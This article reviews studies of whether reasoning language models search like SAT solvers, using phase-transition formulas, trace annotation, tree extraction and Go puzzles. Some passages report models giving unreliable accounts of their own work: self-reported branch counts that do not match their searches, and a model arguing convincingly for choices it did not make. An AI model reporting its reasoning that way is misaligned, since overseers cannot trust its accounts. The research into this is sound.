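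Solvers have little trouble on either side of that point. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes the measured curves: effort is very low below the threshold, jumps at it and soon declines above it. When there are few clauses, solutions are so common that most guesses lead to one. When there are many, a few guesses are enough for unit propagation to produce a contradiction, and the solver closes each branch early. Near 4.27, solutions are rare or absent, and a solver often has to set many variables before a dead end shows. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, add that the usual heuristics give little guidance there, so the solver has to search exhaustively. (The peak describes DPLL and its descendants, not every possible method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for 3-SAT needs exponential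 time in the worst case, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).)

If a model searches as these solvers do, its search should also be longest near 4.27 clauses per variable.

### DeepSeek-R1 on small formulas

In April 2025, Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables. The models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 (the ordinary language model that R1 was made from), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others presented it as a menu puzzle, in which a person who likes nachos and dislikes pie is happy if the order includes nachos or leaves out pie. The model had to either decide whether a solution exists or find one.

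The other four models were right only about 10% of the time in the hard region when they had to find a solution. R1 did better there than the others did on easy formulas. The others' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, as it would if they were guessing, while R1's stayed about the same. That is good evidence that R1 was not guessing, although a formula with ten variables has only 1,024 assignments to check.

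R1's traces, however, grew longer as the number of clauses rose and stayed long well above the threshold, where a solver finishes quickly. Hazra and colleagues explain that when one strategy suggested that a formula was unsatisfiable, R1 often tried others before accepting this. A complete search such as DPLL would not need to, because closing every branch rules out every assignment. R1 was also good at recognizing that a formula was satisfiable but often failed to produce a satisfying assignment. DPLL finds a satisfying assignment whenever it determines that a formula is satisfiable, so R1 probably reached some of its correct verdicts without finishing such a search.

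The researchers then read R1's traces and marked the steps that matched known SAT techniques.

| Technique | What R1 does |
|---|---|
| Unit clauses | Looks for clauses with a single literal and makes that literal true |
| Pure literals | Looks for variables that occur with only one sign and sets them accordingly |
| Most frequent variables | Prefers variables that occur often in the shortest clauses |
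| Lookahead | Works out what a value would lead to before committing to it |
| Unit propagation | Sets the values that earlier choices force |
| Backtracking | Returns to an earlier choice after a contradiction |
| Backjumping | Returns to the choice that caused the contradiction |

GPT-4o, by contrast, assigned values greedily and never went back to change them. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 seems to have learned the logic of search and not just its style. But their analysis is qualitative. They did not count how often each technique occurred or edit the traces to see whether the steps affect the answer. Of the four levels, their hand annotation provides evidence about structure.

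Some of the techniques may also be recited from training data. In one published trace, R1 begins by checking for unit clauses and only then writes that every clause in the formula has three literals. Textbook accounts of DPLL typically begin with this check, and R1's training data very likely included many of them.

The input format also affected R1's search, which was much less orderly on the menu puzzles. There the annotators also found local search, which starts from a full assignment and keeps changing it to repair conflicts. R1 had trouble turning the diners' preferences into clauses. This conversion is not hard on its own, since GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, reached nearly 100% accuracy when it only had to translate the puzzles and a solver then solved them.

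### One failed trace, step by step

Readers can check every step of the trace with the unit-clause check, because the formula is published. The formula has ten variables and 30 clauses, only three clauses per variable. It is satisfiable, for example by making variable 7 true and the other nine false, but R1 concluded that it had no solution.

R1 sets 10 to false, 7 to true, 9 to false, 5 to true and 4 to true, then tries 6 as true. Clause 22 (¬6 ∨ 1 ∨ ¬4) now requires 1 to be true. But R1 has already derived that 2 is false, so clause 10 (¬4 ∨ ¬1 ∨ 2) requires 1 to be false. R1 identifies the contradiction, traces it to the choice of 6, and goes back to set 6 to false. That fails too, so R1 goes back to 5 and sets it to false, which is again what DPLL would do. The solution lies in this branch.

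Along the way it makes several mistakes. The last column of the table follows from working through the formula.

| Situation | What R1 concluded | What was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 true | ¬6 ∨ ¬9 ∨ 3 forces 3 to be true | 9 was false, so the clause already held | None, because this branch fails anyway |
| 6 false, after backtracking | 2 must be false because 3 is true | Backtracking had unset 3 | None, because other clauses make 2 false |
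| 5 and 4 false | ¬10 ∨ 5 ∨ 4 forces 5 to be true | 10 was false, so the clause already held | R1 abandons the branch with the solution |
| After trying 10 true | The formula may be unsatisfiable | Part of the tree was unexplored | Wrong final answer |

R1 tries the right alternatives in a sensible order until near the end, when it misreads a three-literal clause and loses the solution. It makes this mistake twice, each time treating a clause that already has a true literal as if it still needed one. *SATQuest* (2025) reports similar errors in other traces from R1 and from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Both models often misread the "or" within clauses or confused positive and negative literals. Hazra and colleagues also describe a trace in which R1 considered only 47 of 48 clauses.

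The stale value of 3 is a different kind of error. When a solver abandons a guess, it unsets every value that depended on it. In a trace, the old line remains, and the model has to work out that it no longer applies. The models that Phua and colleagues trained on full search traces had a related weakness, since the earlier steps of a search influenced their choices even when the current state was the same.

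Plain DPLL would have made both of the returns in this trace, although Hazra and colleagues describe many of R1's returns as backjumps. Neither return skips a choice that was still open. The first goes back to 6, which was R1's latest choice because R1 took every value it set afterwards to be forced. The second goes from 6 back to 5 and passes 4, but there was nothing else to try at 4, because another clause forces it to be true when 7 and 5 are true.

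The trace also fails the test for conflict learning. R1 explains the first contradiction quite well, writing that if 6 is true, clause 22 requires one value for variable 1 and clause 10 requires the other. A solver could then combine the two clauses in a single resolution step, which removes variable 1 and gives ¬4 ∨ ¬6 ∨ 2, meaning that 4 and 6 cannot both be true unless 2 is. This new clause follows from the formula alone, so it would hold in every other branch. R1 never writes it down and concludes from the conflict only that it should now try 6 false.

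The annotators labelled such passages "self-reflection", which covers any discussion of what went wrong. Discussing a cause goes beyond plain DPLL and might help a model decide where to backtrack to, but it is conflict learning only if the model keeps a constraint and reuses it. Hazra and colleagues do not describe a case in which R1 did this, though the published trace is abridged and one failure is weak evidence of how often R1 stores constraints elsewhere.

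### Asking models to count their own branches

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, July 2026) looked directly for the peak that solvers show. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. In the first experiment, every formula had 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. The prompt asked the model to solve the formula step by step, then report whether it was satisfiable, how many branches it had explored and how many conflicts it had met.

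For a conflict-learning solver, the median number of branches peaks sharply near the threshold. The branch counts that the models reported mostly stayed low or varied without a pattern. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's counts rose clearly, but its verdicts did not follow the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Zhang and colleagues infer that the reported branches do not reflect a solver-like search.

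These numbers are self-reported, though, and nobody counted branches in the models' traces. A model could search faithfully and still be unable to count hundreds of events in its own trace, or it could make up a plausible number. The prompt also told models to output only the requested items, with no explanation, so a model that writes no separate trace may have had no written search to count. The paper partly accepts this objection, noting among its threats to validity that it excluded the self-reported counts because they did not match solver depth. Its conclusion still cites the mismatch as a finding. The experiment is good evidence that models' reports of how much they searched are unreliable, but weak evidence about whether they searched.

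The verdicts are more informative. Most of the models called nearly everything satisfiable, which gives high accuracy when there are few clauses and very low accuracy when there are many. To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single edit, such as flipping the sign of one literal. Their metric, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right:

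ADR = (pairs with both verdicts correct) ÷ (all pairs)

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy and an ADR of 0. Flipping a coin also gives 50% accuracy, but an ADR of 0.25. If a model is right on every satisfiable formula and on 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its accuracy is 80% and its ADR is 0.6. ADR cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the kind of formula it handles worse.

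With 25 variables, GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79, while the models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2, worse than a coin flip, because they were biased towards answering "satisfiable". With 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell to 0.35, and only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. It did very well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and a fast general method. When the 25-variable 3-SAT formulas were converted into an equivalent graph problem, GPT-5's ADR dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27. This drop resembles R1's trouble with menus, though the standard conversion also makes the problem much larger.

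A high ADR shows that a model responds to the logic of a formula and not just to its general appearance. It does not show how the model reached its verdicts, because ADR is calculated only from the verdicts themselves. A model can also answer "satisfiable" correctly without having found a solution. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (February 2026), a study of 2-SAT, therefore also required an assignment that a program could check. It notes that models can score deceptively well on verdicts by answering "satisfiable" too often.

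The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. Hazra and colleagues read the traces of one reasoning model on formulas with up to ten variables and found an error-prone search. Zhang and colleagues worked mostly with larger formulas and saw only answers. R1 might search in much the same way at 75 variables but make too many errors to finish.

### Measured effort

Trace length avoids the problem of self-reports because the company running the model counts the tokens. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, July 2026) used this measure with a better set of formulas. In random 3-SAT, the solver's effort changes with the number of clauses per variable, so a model that responds only to the number of clauses per variable could appear to track the effort. Verma separated the two with parity puzzles on graphs. Each edge is a variable, and at each point of the graph an odd or an even number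 of edges must be true, but no assignment meets all these requirements. If the graph looks like a ladder, the contradiction has a short proof. If it is an expander, a graph whose parts are all densely connected to one another, every proof by resolution is exponentially long. The two kinds of formula have almost the same number of clauses per variable, but at about 60 variables a conflict-learning solver needed a median of 5,550 conflicts on the expanders and 117 on the ladders.

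Only one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave enough usable answers. On formulas with 12 to 30 variables and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on the expanders and 9,998 on the ladders, the reverse of the solver's order. The solver's gap between the two is much smaller at these sizes, so Verma repeated the test with larger formulas and twice the token limit. The medians were then 19,976 on the expanders and 17,889 on the ladders, a difference that could be due to chance.

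The longest traces came from random formulas with about six clauses per variable, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the solver. At the lower limit, Nemotron used its full allowance on all 28 that it answered and got almost all of them wrong. It made no mistakes on the satisfiable control formulas. This fits what Hazra and colleagues saw in R1, whose traces also stayed long where the solver needs little work. Both models seem to have trouble ending a search. Once they find a solution, they can check it and stop, but to establish that none exists, they have to rely on having covered every branch correctly.

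Token counts are still a rough measure. They include restatements and repeated checks, and variation in these could hide a search with the right number of branches. The count also stops at the token limit, where the differences might be largest. For this model and these formulas, the result rules out a trace whose length rises and falls with a modern solver's work. The implications for DPLL are less clear, because the ladders could also be hard for a model that backtracks without learning clauses, and Verma compared the traces only with clause-learning solvers.

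Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses of some well-known unsatisfiable formulas, which leaves their logic unchanged. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, fell from 100% to 6.7%. A complete search gives the same answer whatever the variable names and clause order, so Llama 3.3's original answers cannot have come from one. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy hardly changed, but it got nearly all of these formulas wrong in both versions.

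None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, so the limits of 25 and 50 variables may be out of date. New tests from that period use logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses written clues to assign attributes such as names, cars and animals to a row of houses. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (November 2026) adds 400 larger puzzles to the 1,000 in the ZebraLogic collection, whose largest puzzles have six houses with six properties each, or 720^6 (about 10^17) possible arrangements before any clues are applied. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (September 2026) keeps the number of possible arrangements roughly the same but chooses puzzles that cause a solver many more conflicts. This second approach is more useful for studying search, because a large puzzle can still be easy if its clues determine one cell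 after another.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Researchers can also compare a model's stated reason for choosing a branching variable with the choice itself. In *Learning How to Cube* (May 2026), Erata, Kouteili and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the variable on which to split a formula. Ordinary software then made the split, and a conflict-learning solver worked on the parts. Over five attempts, the combination solved 53 of 100 competition problems, the same as the best hand-written rule. On a single attempt, the rule solved 52 and the combination solved 46.

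The model wrote one to three sentences before each choice. Erata and colleagues had another language model sort 388 of these traces by the SAT heuristics in them, allowing more than one per trace. It found reasoning about how often a variable occurs in 73.5% of the traces, about splitting the formula evenly in 43.8%, and about making the parts simpler in 43.6%. It found unit propagation in only 2.3%. Two human experts also labelled 50 traces, and their agreement was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.37 with each other and 0.45 and 0.48 with the sorting model.

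The reason "it appears in many clauses" cannot explain why the model picked a particular variable for its first split, because 99% of the variables in the median formula tie for the highest frequency. The model's pick was among the most frequent 10% of variables in 79% of cases, but a random choice did nearly as well, at 74%, and the untrained Qwen model also reached 79%.

The training gives another reason for doubt, because the smaller model learned partly from explanations that a larger model wrote after a search program had made the decisions. In the second stage of training, Erata and colleagues gave the larger model a variable that the program had selected and asked it to argue for that variable as though it had made the choice itself. The larger model wrote such arguments for the worst candidates as well as the best.

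## Turning traces into search trees and measuring them

The partial solutions in a trace are better evidence of search than the reasons stated there, because a model can generate a convincing argument for a choice it did not make. Hazra and colleagues identified such partial solutions by hand. To study thousands of traces, researchers use a second language model to count certain behaviours or reconstruct the whole search tree.

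### Counting behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** explicitly giving up an approach after detecting an error.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working from the goal towards the starting point, for example by noting that a target of 75 requires a number that divides it.

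The researchers wanted to know why the same reinforcement learning on Countdown brought Qwen-2.5-3B to about 60% accuracy but Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, to only about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often before the training began. They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that displayed the behaviours, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, while filler text of the same length did not help. This is good evidence that the behaviours themselves help a model learn. The result also fits the experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which the model that already knew how to backtrack gained most from reinforcement learning.

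However, a count of behaviours does not show which earlier step the model returns to when it backtracks, and it can miss search that the model does not comment on. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still searching, but with fewer words that a classifier could recognize.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, labelled individual steps in traces by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics problems. New proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. Deductions made up 62.0% and 74.6%, leaving less than 5% of each model's steps for verification and backtracking together. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, so it often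 dropped an idea before working it out.

Labelling every step of 500,000 traces would have cost too much, so Li and colleagues also measured the share of steps in each R1 trace that contained words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". A Qwen3-8B model trained on the half of the traces with the lowest shares averaged 59.6% on five benchmarks. Training on all the traces gave 57.4%, and training on the half with the highest shares gave 56.2%. Keyword counts therefore carry some information about a large collection of traces, but they are much less reliable for a single trace.

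### From text to tree

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts search trees from traces in two passes with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first pass produces the tree layer, in which each node is a partial solution and each edge links a partial solution to the one it builds on. In the second pass, Gemini receives the problem, the trace and the tree, and produces the jump layer, which lists the moves from node to node and labels each one as calculation, verification or backtracking. The researchers call these moves jumps because a trace can go directly between nodes that no edge connects.

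One of their examples comes from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Given 2, 8, 10 and 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first tries 2 × ((8/10) × 10), gets 16 and notes that this is not 24. It then divides 10 by 10, adds 2 and multiplies by 8, which works. Finally, it checks the sum and writes the answer out again. The tree looks like this:

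- 2, 8, 10, 10
  - 8/10, with 2 and 10 left
    - (8/10) × 10, with 2 left
      - 2 × ((8/10) × 10) = 16
  - 10/10, with 2 and 8 left
    - 10/10 + 2, with 8 left
      - (10/10 + 2) × 8 = 24

The jump layer has three calculations ending at 16, a backtrack to the root, three calculations ending at 24, and then the check. Claude writes "actually" twice, once when it leaves the failed attempt and once before it rewrites the finished answer. A program that counted backtracks by this word would find two, but the tree contains only one.

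DeepSeek-R1's trace on the same numbers shows the difference more clearly. R1 writes "wait" six times, but only three of these introduce a new combination. The other three introduce a comment on a result, a reminder of a rule of the game, and a reaction to finding the solution. R1 also backtracks without any such word when it goes from 8 × 2 + (10 − 10) to 8 × 2 + (10 + 10), keeping 8 × 2 and changing what comes after it.

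### Six measurements

Most of the six metrics are about attempts. An attempt means reaching a leaf (the end of a branch) by calculation. Going back to a leaf only to check it does not count.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of leaves in the tree, including unfinished solutions |
| Jump distance | Average number of edges between the leaves of consecutive attempts |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that give a correct answer |
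| Verification rate | Share of all moves labelled as verification |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one |
| Forgetting rate | Share of traces that reach the same leaf by calculation more than once |

If a trace makes M attempts, ending at leaves v₁ to v_M, and d counts the edges between two leaves, the jump distance is:

jump distance = [d(v₁, v₂) + d(v₂, v₃) + … + d(v_M−1, v_M)] ÷ (M − 1)

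Claude's trace has two attempts. The path from 16 to 24 goes up three edges to the root and down three, so the jump distance is 6, the largest possible in this game.

Each trace scores 0 or 1 for forgetting, and the forgetting rate is the average over all traces. Claude's trace scores 0. It would score 1 if Claude had later worked out 2 × ((8/10) × 10) again as a fresh idea. The metric misses some repetition because it counts only leaves. In the trace above, R1 calculates 10 − 8/2 = 6 three times within a few lines, but this doesn't count as forgetting because 6 is an intermediate result.

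### Where extraction can go wrong

Zeng and colleagues tested their extractor on the Game of 24 using 82 known trees. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a trace for each tree, and people corrected the traces. The trees the extractor recovered from these traces scored 0.943 for tree similarity and 0.940 for jump similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

These scores are weaker evidence of accurate extraction than they appear. Tree similarity depends on how many nodes one would have to add or delete to turn one tree into the other, not on what the nodes contain. Jump similarity compares how often each type of move follows each other type, but not where the moves lead. An extractor could score perfectly on both and still record a backtrack to the wrong node. Gemini also had an advantage because it had generated most of the text itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the same traces, scored 0.867 and 0.672.

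In a more informative check, the researchers inspected trees extracted from real traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They judged 81% of the trees for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% of those for QwQ-32B to be correct. When they ran the extractor three times, at least one tree was correct for 90% and 94% of the traces, respectively, but a user would not know which one. Building a tree made solution counts more accurate. On the 82 test traces, the count was off by 0.62 on average, compared with 2.12 when Gemini estimated it directly from the text. For forgetting, the tree made little difference (89% accuracy against 87%).

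A more basic problem is that the extractor produces a tree whether or not the text has one. The MATH-500 prompt requires all steps within one attempt to form a single chain, even if they do not depend on each other. When the model drops one approach and starts another, the extractor must add a backtrack to the parent of the new attempt, even if the text never mentions going back. A list of unrelated guesses would therefore become a tree with a backtrack after every guess. The "backtracking" label in this data shows that the model changed course, but not that it kept track of an earlier partial solution and returned to it.

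Board games reduce the problem because every move has coordinates. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* used GPT-5 to convert each trace into a nested list of moves, with instructions not to infer any that the trace did not name, and checked the results against human-made trees.

### More exploration and more forgetting

Zeng and colleagues compared five reasoning models on MATH-500 and the Game of 24. On MATH-500, the models made few attempts. These were close together in the tree, and a large share succeeded. On the Game of 24, the models made many more attempts and jumped much further between them. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta were about equally accurate, but R1 made more attempts and a smaller share of them succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored little, but this may only be because the researchers limited it to 1,048 tokens to save money. With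 10,000 tokens, it solved every Game of 24 problem.

They also compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. On the Game of 24, the share of successful attempts was similar within each pair. The reasoning models solved more problems because they made more attempts and spread them more widely. They also verified more, kept going more often after finding a correct answer, and forgot more.

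A model can have a higher rate of forgetting without having a worse memory, because a trace counts as forgetting if it repeats even one leaf, and a model that makes more attempts has more chances to repeat one. If every attempt after the first had a 2% chance of repeating an earlier one, about 8% of traces with five attempts would count as forgetting, and about 32% of traces with twenty. The result still shows that these models, unlike a depth-first search, have no reliable record of what they have already tried.

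Zeng and colleagues put up to three of R1's traces into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With each added example, the models' mix of calculation, verification and backtracking became more like R1's, but the shape of their trees did not become consistently more similar, and their accuracy did not consistently improve. A model can evidently imitate the moves of a search from a few examples without organizing its solutions differently. Reinforcement learning had a more substantial effect on small Qwen models, whose jump distance rose during training on the Game of 24 and fell during training on mathematics.

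### Choosing answers by jump distance

Jump distance can also help pick an answer. On the Game of 24, Zeng and colleagues drew three responses per problem and kept the one with the largest jump distance. With this method, QwQ-32B reached 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for a majority vote among the three, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 84%, compared with 77%.

A majority vote is a weak baseline here because different correct answers can split the vote, as in Countdown. For QwQ-32B, Gemini's direct judgement of how exploratory each trace was matched the tree's 82%. In practice, neither method is needed for this game, since a few sums are enough to check an answer.

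On Sudoku and ZebraLogic puzzles, the researchers instead kept the response with the *smallest* jump distance. Grok 3 Mini Beta's accuracy rose from 91% to 96% on 6×6 Sudokus and from 31% to 38% on ZebraLogic. Jump distance is therefore not a general measure of good reasoning, and someone has to decide in advance whether a larger or smaller value is better for the puzzle. The chosen Sudoku traces had an average jump distance of only 0.71. Two different leaves are always at least two edges apart, so most of these traces probably never moved from one solution to a different one, and the method seems mostly to pick Sudoku responses that went straight to an answer.

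### Search Efficiency in Go

*TsuGO* measures how much of a search is in the right part of the tree. In its Go problems, the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones however the opponent replies. The main test has 600 problems at three levels of difficulty. In one version, the model chooses among four candidate first moves, and in the other it must produce the move without a list.

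Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each trace into a tree of moves, in which every branch ends in a judgement of win, loss or unclear. The tree omits moves that appear in the trace without analysis. Two human experts checked 300 trees and found the set of first moves right in 98%, the links between moves in 95% and the final judgements in 93%.

The benchmark's main score runs from 0 to 100:

Search Efficiency = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)]

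W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. F is 1 if the trace explores the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. R is the number of wrong first moves explored before the correct one, divided by the number of first moves considered. A trace that never considers the correct first move has R = 1 and scores 0 overall.

A useful baseline is a model that tries the four candidates in random order and spends equally long on each. On average, its W is 0.75, its F is 0.25 and its R is 0.375, so it scores 32.5. The table gives accuracy first and Search Efficiency second.

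| System | Easy, four candidates | Easy, no candidates | Hard, four candidates | Hard, no candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% / 47 | 65% / 47 | 33% / 37 | 19% / 15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% / 40 | 28% / 26 | 34% / 33 | 4% / 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% / 38 | 17% / 19 | 34% / 34 | 5% / 8 |
| Unguided tree search | 33% / 36 | 5% / 13 | 22% / 31 | 1% / 13 |
| KataGo | 97% / 97 | 49% / 53 | 58% / 57 | 43% / 42 |

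Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy falls from 80% on easy problems with candidates to 19% on hard problems without them. Most of the drop comes from problem difficulty. Moving from easy to hard problems lowers accuracy by about 46 points with or without candidates, while removing the candidates lowers it by 15 points on easy problems and 14 on hard ones. On hard problems with four candidates, all three language models score only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and their Search Efficiency is close to the random baseline.

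Gemini's Search Efficiency is also calculated from summaries of its traces. These summaries may leave out abandoned branches, which would make the search look more efficient than it was but would not affect Gemini's measured accuracy.

The two programs at the bottom of the table are included for comparison with the models. The unguided program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations and tries a move more often if it has done well so far. KataGo also searches a tree, but a neural network trained on Go suggests moves and judges positions. Each program was limited to 200 continuations or position visits per problem. *TsuGO* concludes that most language models are much closer to unguided search than to KataGo. On hard problems without candidates, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 have a lower Search Efficiency than the unguided program, though they find the right move more often.

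But Search Efficiency depends more on where a system looks than on which algorithm it follows. Suppose a depth-first search refutes three wrong moves and then proves that the fourth works. The formula counts all three refutations as waste, even though the search made no mistake. KataGo scores well largely because its network is already good at predicting which moves are worth trying. The comparison is also rough, since the programs' scores come from how often they visit each first move, while the models' scores come from the nodes in a text. DeepSeek-R1's trees have about 20 nodes, and the unguided program's have thousands.

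### The closest algorithm

Two less prominent numbers in *TsuGO* reveal more about the algorithm: how many first moves a trace considers, and how often it switches between them. On easy problems with four candidates, DeepSeek-R1 considered all four and switched 3.3 times on average, when three switches are the minimum for visiting each once. Without candidates, it considered 5.6 first moves and switched 4.8 times, against a minimum of 4.6. R1 therefore seems to take up a move, follow it for a while, and go on to the next without coming back. This is the order of a depth-first search. Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, keeps returning to earlier moves to divide its effort again. (The extractor reuses a node when a trace repeats a move, so a return that adds nothing new leaves no mark, and the real number of returns may be higher.)

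R1 does not seem to have chosen the order with much skill. On easy problems with four candidate moves, it explored the correct move first 30% of the time, close to the 25% it would get by going down the shuffled list.

R1's search also falls well short of a complete depth-first search. On hard problems, the deepest branch in R1's trees averages fewer than five levels, including the final judgement, while the reference solutions average about twelve. R1 also often closes a branch based on a judgement about the position, whereas a complete search may close one only after every continuation has failed.

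Traces on the Game of 24 are less orderly. With four different numbers, there are 36 possible first operations, then 18, then 6. A depth-first search through all of them would have an average jump distance of about 2.4, because most consecutive attempts differ only in the last operation. Independent random guesses would average about 5.9, because they nearly always differ from the first operation on. In the majority-vote test, QwQ-32B averaged 4.2 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 3.3. Both averages fall between those of depth-first search and random guessing, but unfinished attempts shorten the distances, so the models may be closer to guessing than they appear.

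The measured trees most closely resemble one classical algorithm, a shallow depth-first search that follows a few plausible branches and leaves the rest unexplored. The resemblance is closer in Go than in arithmetic puzzles, where the models often start over, and it is much too loose to call the procedure DPLL. The trees provide very little evidence about conflict learning because their nodes are partial solutions, which cannot represent a learned clause. Such a clause would show up only as branches that the trace never enters.

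## Whether models remember failed branches and learn from conflicts

Testing whether a model learns from a failure requires looking at what it does afterwards. Suppose a model working on the six-clause formula has made a, b and x true and reached a contradiction. It could avoid trying those same three values again. It could stay out of that branch altogether, so that it doesn't start working out y there 50 lines later. Only a third response, deriving a constraint that also prunes other branches, is conflict learning.

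A depth-first search needs no record of its failures to avoid repeating an attempt or returning to a rejected branch, because it goes through the alternatives in a fixed order. A language model doesn't have to follow such an order, but its trace keeps every failure available to it, along with whatever it wrote about the cause. If the model repeats a mistake, it failed to use information it had. Zeng and colleagues measured a forgetting rate that covers only repeated attempts, not rejected branches or learned constraints.

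### Following the state of a search

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks what a model has established, assumed and rejected at each step of a trace. It covers 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on ZebraLogic's logic grids, the Game of 24 and PlanBench, a set of planning problems such as restacking blocks. The model could write up to 8,192 tokens on the first two tasks and 16,000 on the third.

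A larger Qwen model first labels each step with one of seven operations. It also translates the step into a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are written the same way.

| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Works out a result | Adds a node below the one the result depends on |
| Assume | Opens a hypothesis | Starts a branch |
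| Verify | Checks a result | Records the verdict on its node |
| Prune | Rejects a result or hypothesis | Closes the node and everything below it |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | Marks the node as the answer |
| Restate | Repeats a result without deriving it | Records the repetition |
| Meta | Makes a remark without content, such as "let me think" | None |

An ordinary program then replays these operations and builds the tree. Each node holds everything established in the steps leading to it, such as the cells filled so far or the numbers still unused. A program can solve these tasks easily, so ARBOR can also check at each node whether a correct solution is still reachable. For a logic grid, it compares the node with the puzzle's only solution; for the Game of 24, it works through the remaining arithmetic; and for a plan, it runs a planner from that point. Two further checks test whether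 a new result follows from what came before and whether a final answer is correct.

With the tree and the checks in place, the program looks for eleven kinds of failure. For each kind, the odds ratio in the table compares traces that contain the failure with traces of the same length on the same task that don't. A ratio above 1 means that traces with the failure are more likely to end in a wrong answer.

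| Failure | What the model does | Share of traces | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Derives a result it already has | 59% | 0.98 |
| Derivation after pruning | Derives something from a hypothesis it has rejected | 56% | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Checks a result again when nothing has changed | 82% | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Sets the same subgoal again without progress | 29% | 1.28 |
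| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still work | 47% | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 16% | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching with a correct solution in hand | 24% | 0.08 |
| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 7% | 10.12 |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results do not permit | 74% | 2.90 |
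| False rejection | Rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 30% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records a check whose outcome its results contradict | 48% | 1.70 |

Two of the ratios follow largely from the definitions. Premature finalization means committing to an answer that fails the check, so it tends to occur in traces with wrong answers. A model can make a post-answer attempt only after finding a correct solution, so most traces with such attempts end with a correct answer.

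### Deriving the same thing twice

Models re-derived an earlier result in 87% of the logic-grid traces, 69% of the Game of 24 traces and 35% of the planning traces. The original result was a median of 29 steps back on the grids and 70 in the Game of 24. The wording often differs, so these repeats are hard to find by matching text. In one trace with the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, Qwen tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it. Three steps later it writes "How about" and works out (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which is the same calculation.

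Some re-derivations would not count as forgetting in classical search. DPLL derives a result again when it needs it in another branch, as it did in the worked example. On the grids, 40% of the repeated results were off the path that led to the original.

Derivation after pruning is a clearer departure from DPLL, which never returns to a branch it has closed. Qwen returned to a closed branch in 48% of the logic-grid traces and 82% of the Game of 24 traces. The traces contained an explicit reconsideration of the rejection in only 16% of the cases on the grids and 4% in the Game of 24. In the rest, Qwen continued as if the branch were open. The branch had been closed correctly in 91% of the cases on the grids and 78% in the Game of 24, and work in correctly closed branches was almost never used in the final answer. When Qwen had closed a branch by mistake, returning to it sometimes repaired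 the error. On the grids, a third of these returns produced something that the final answer used.

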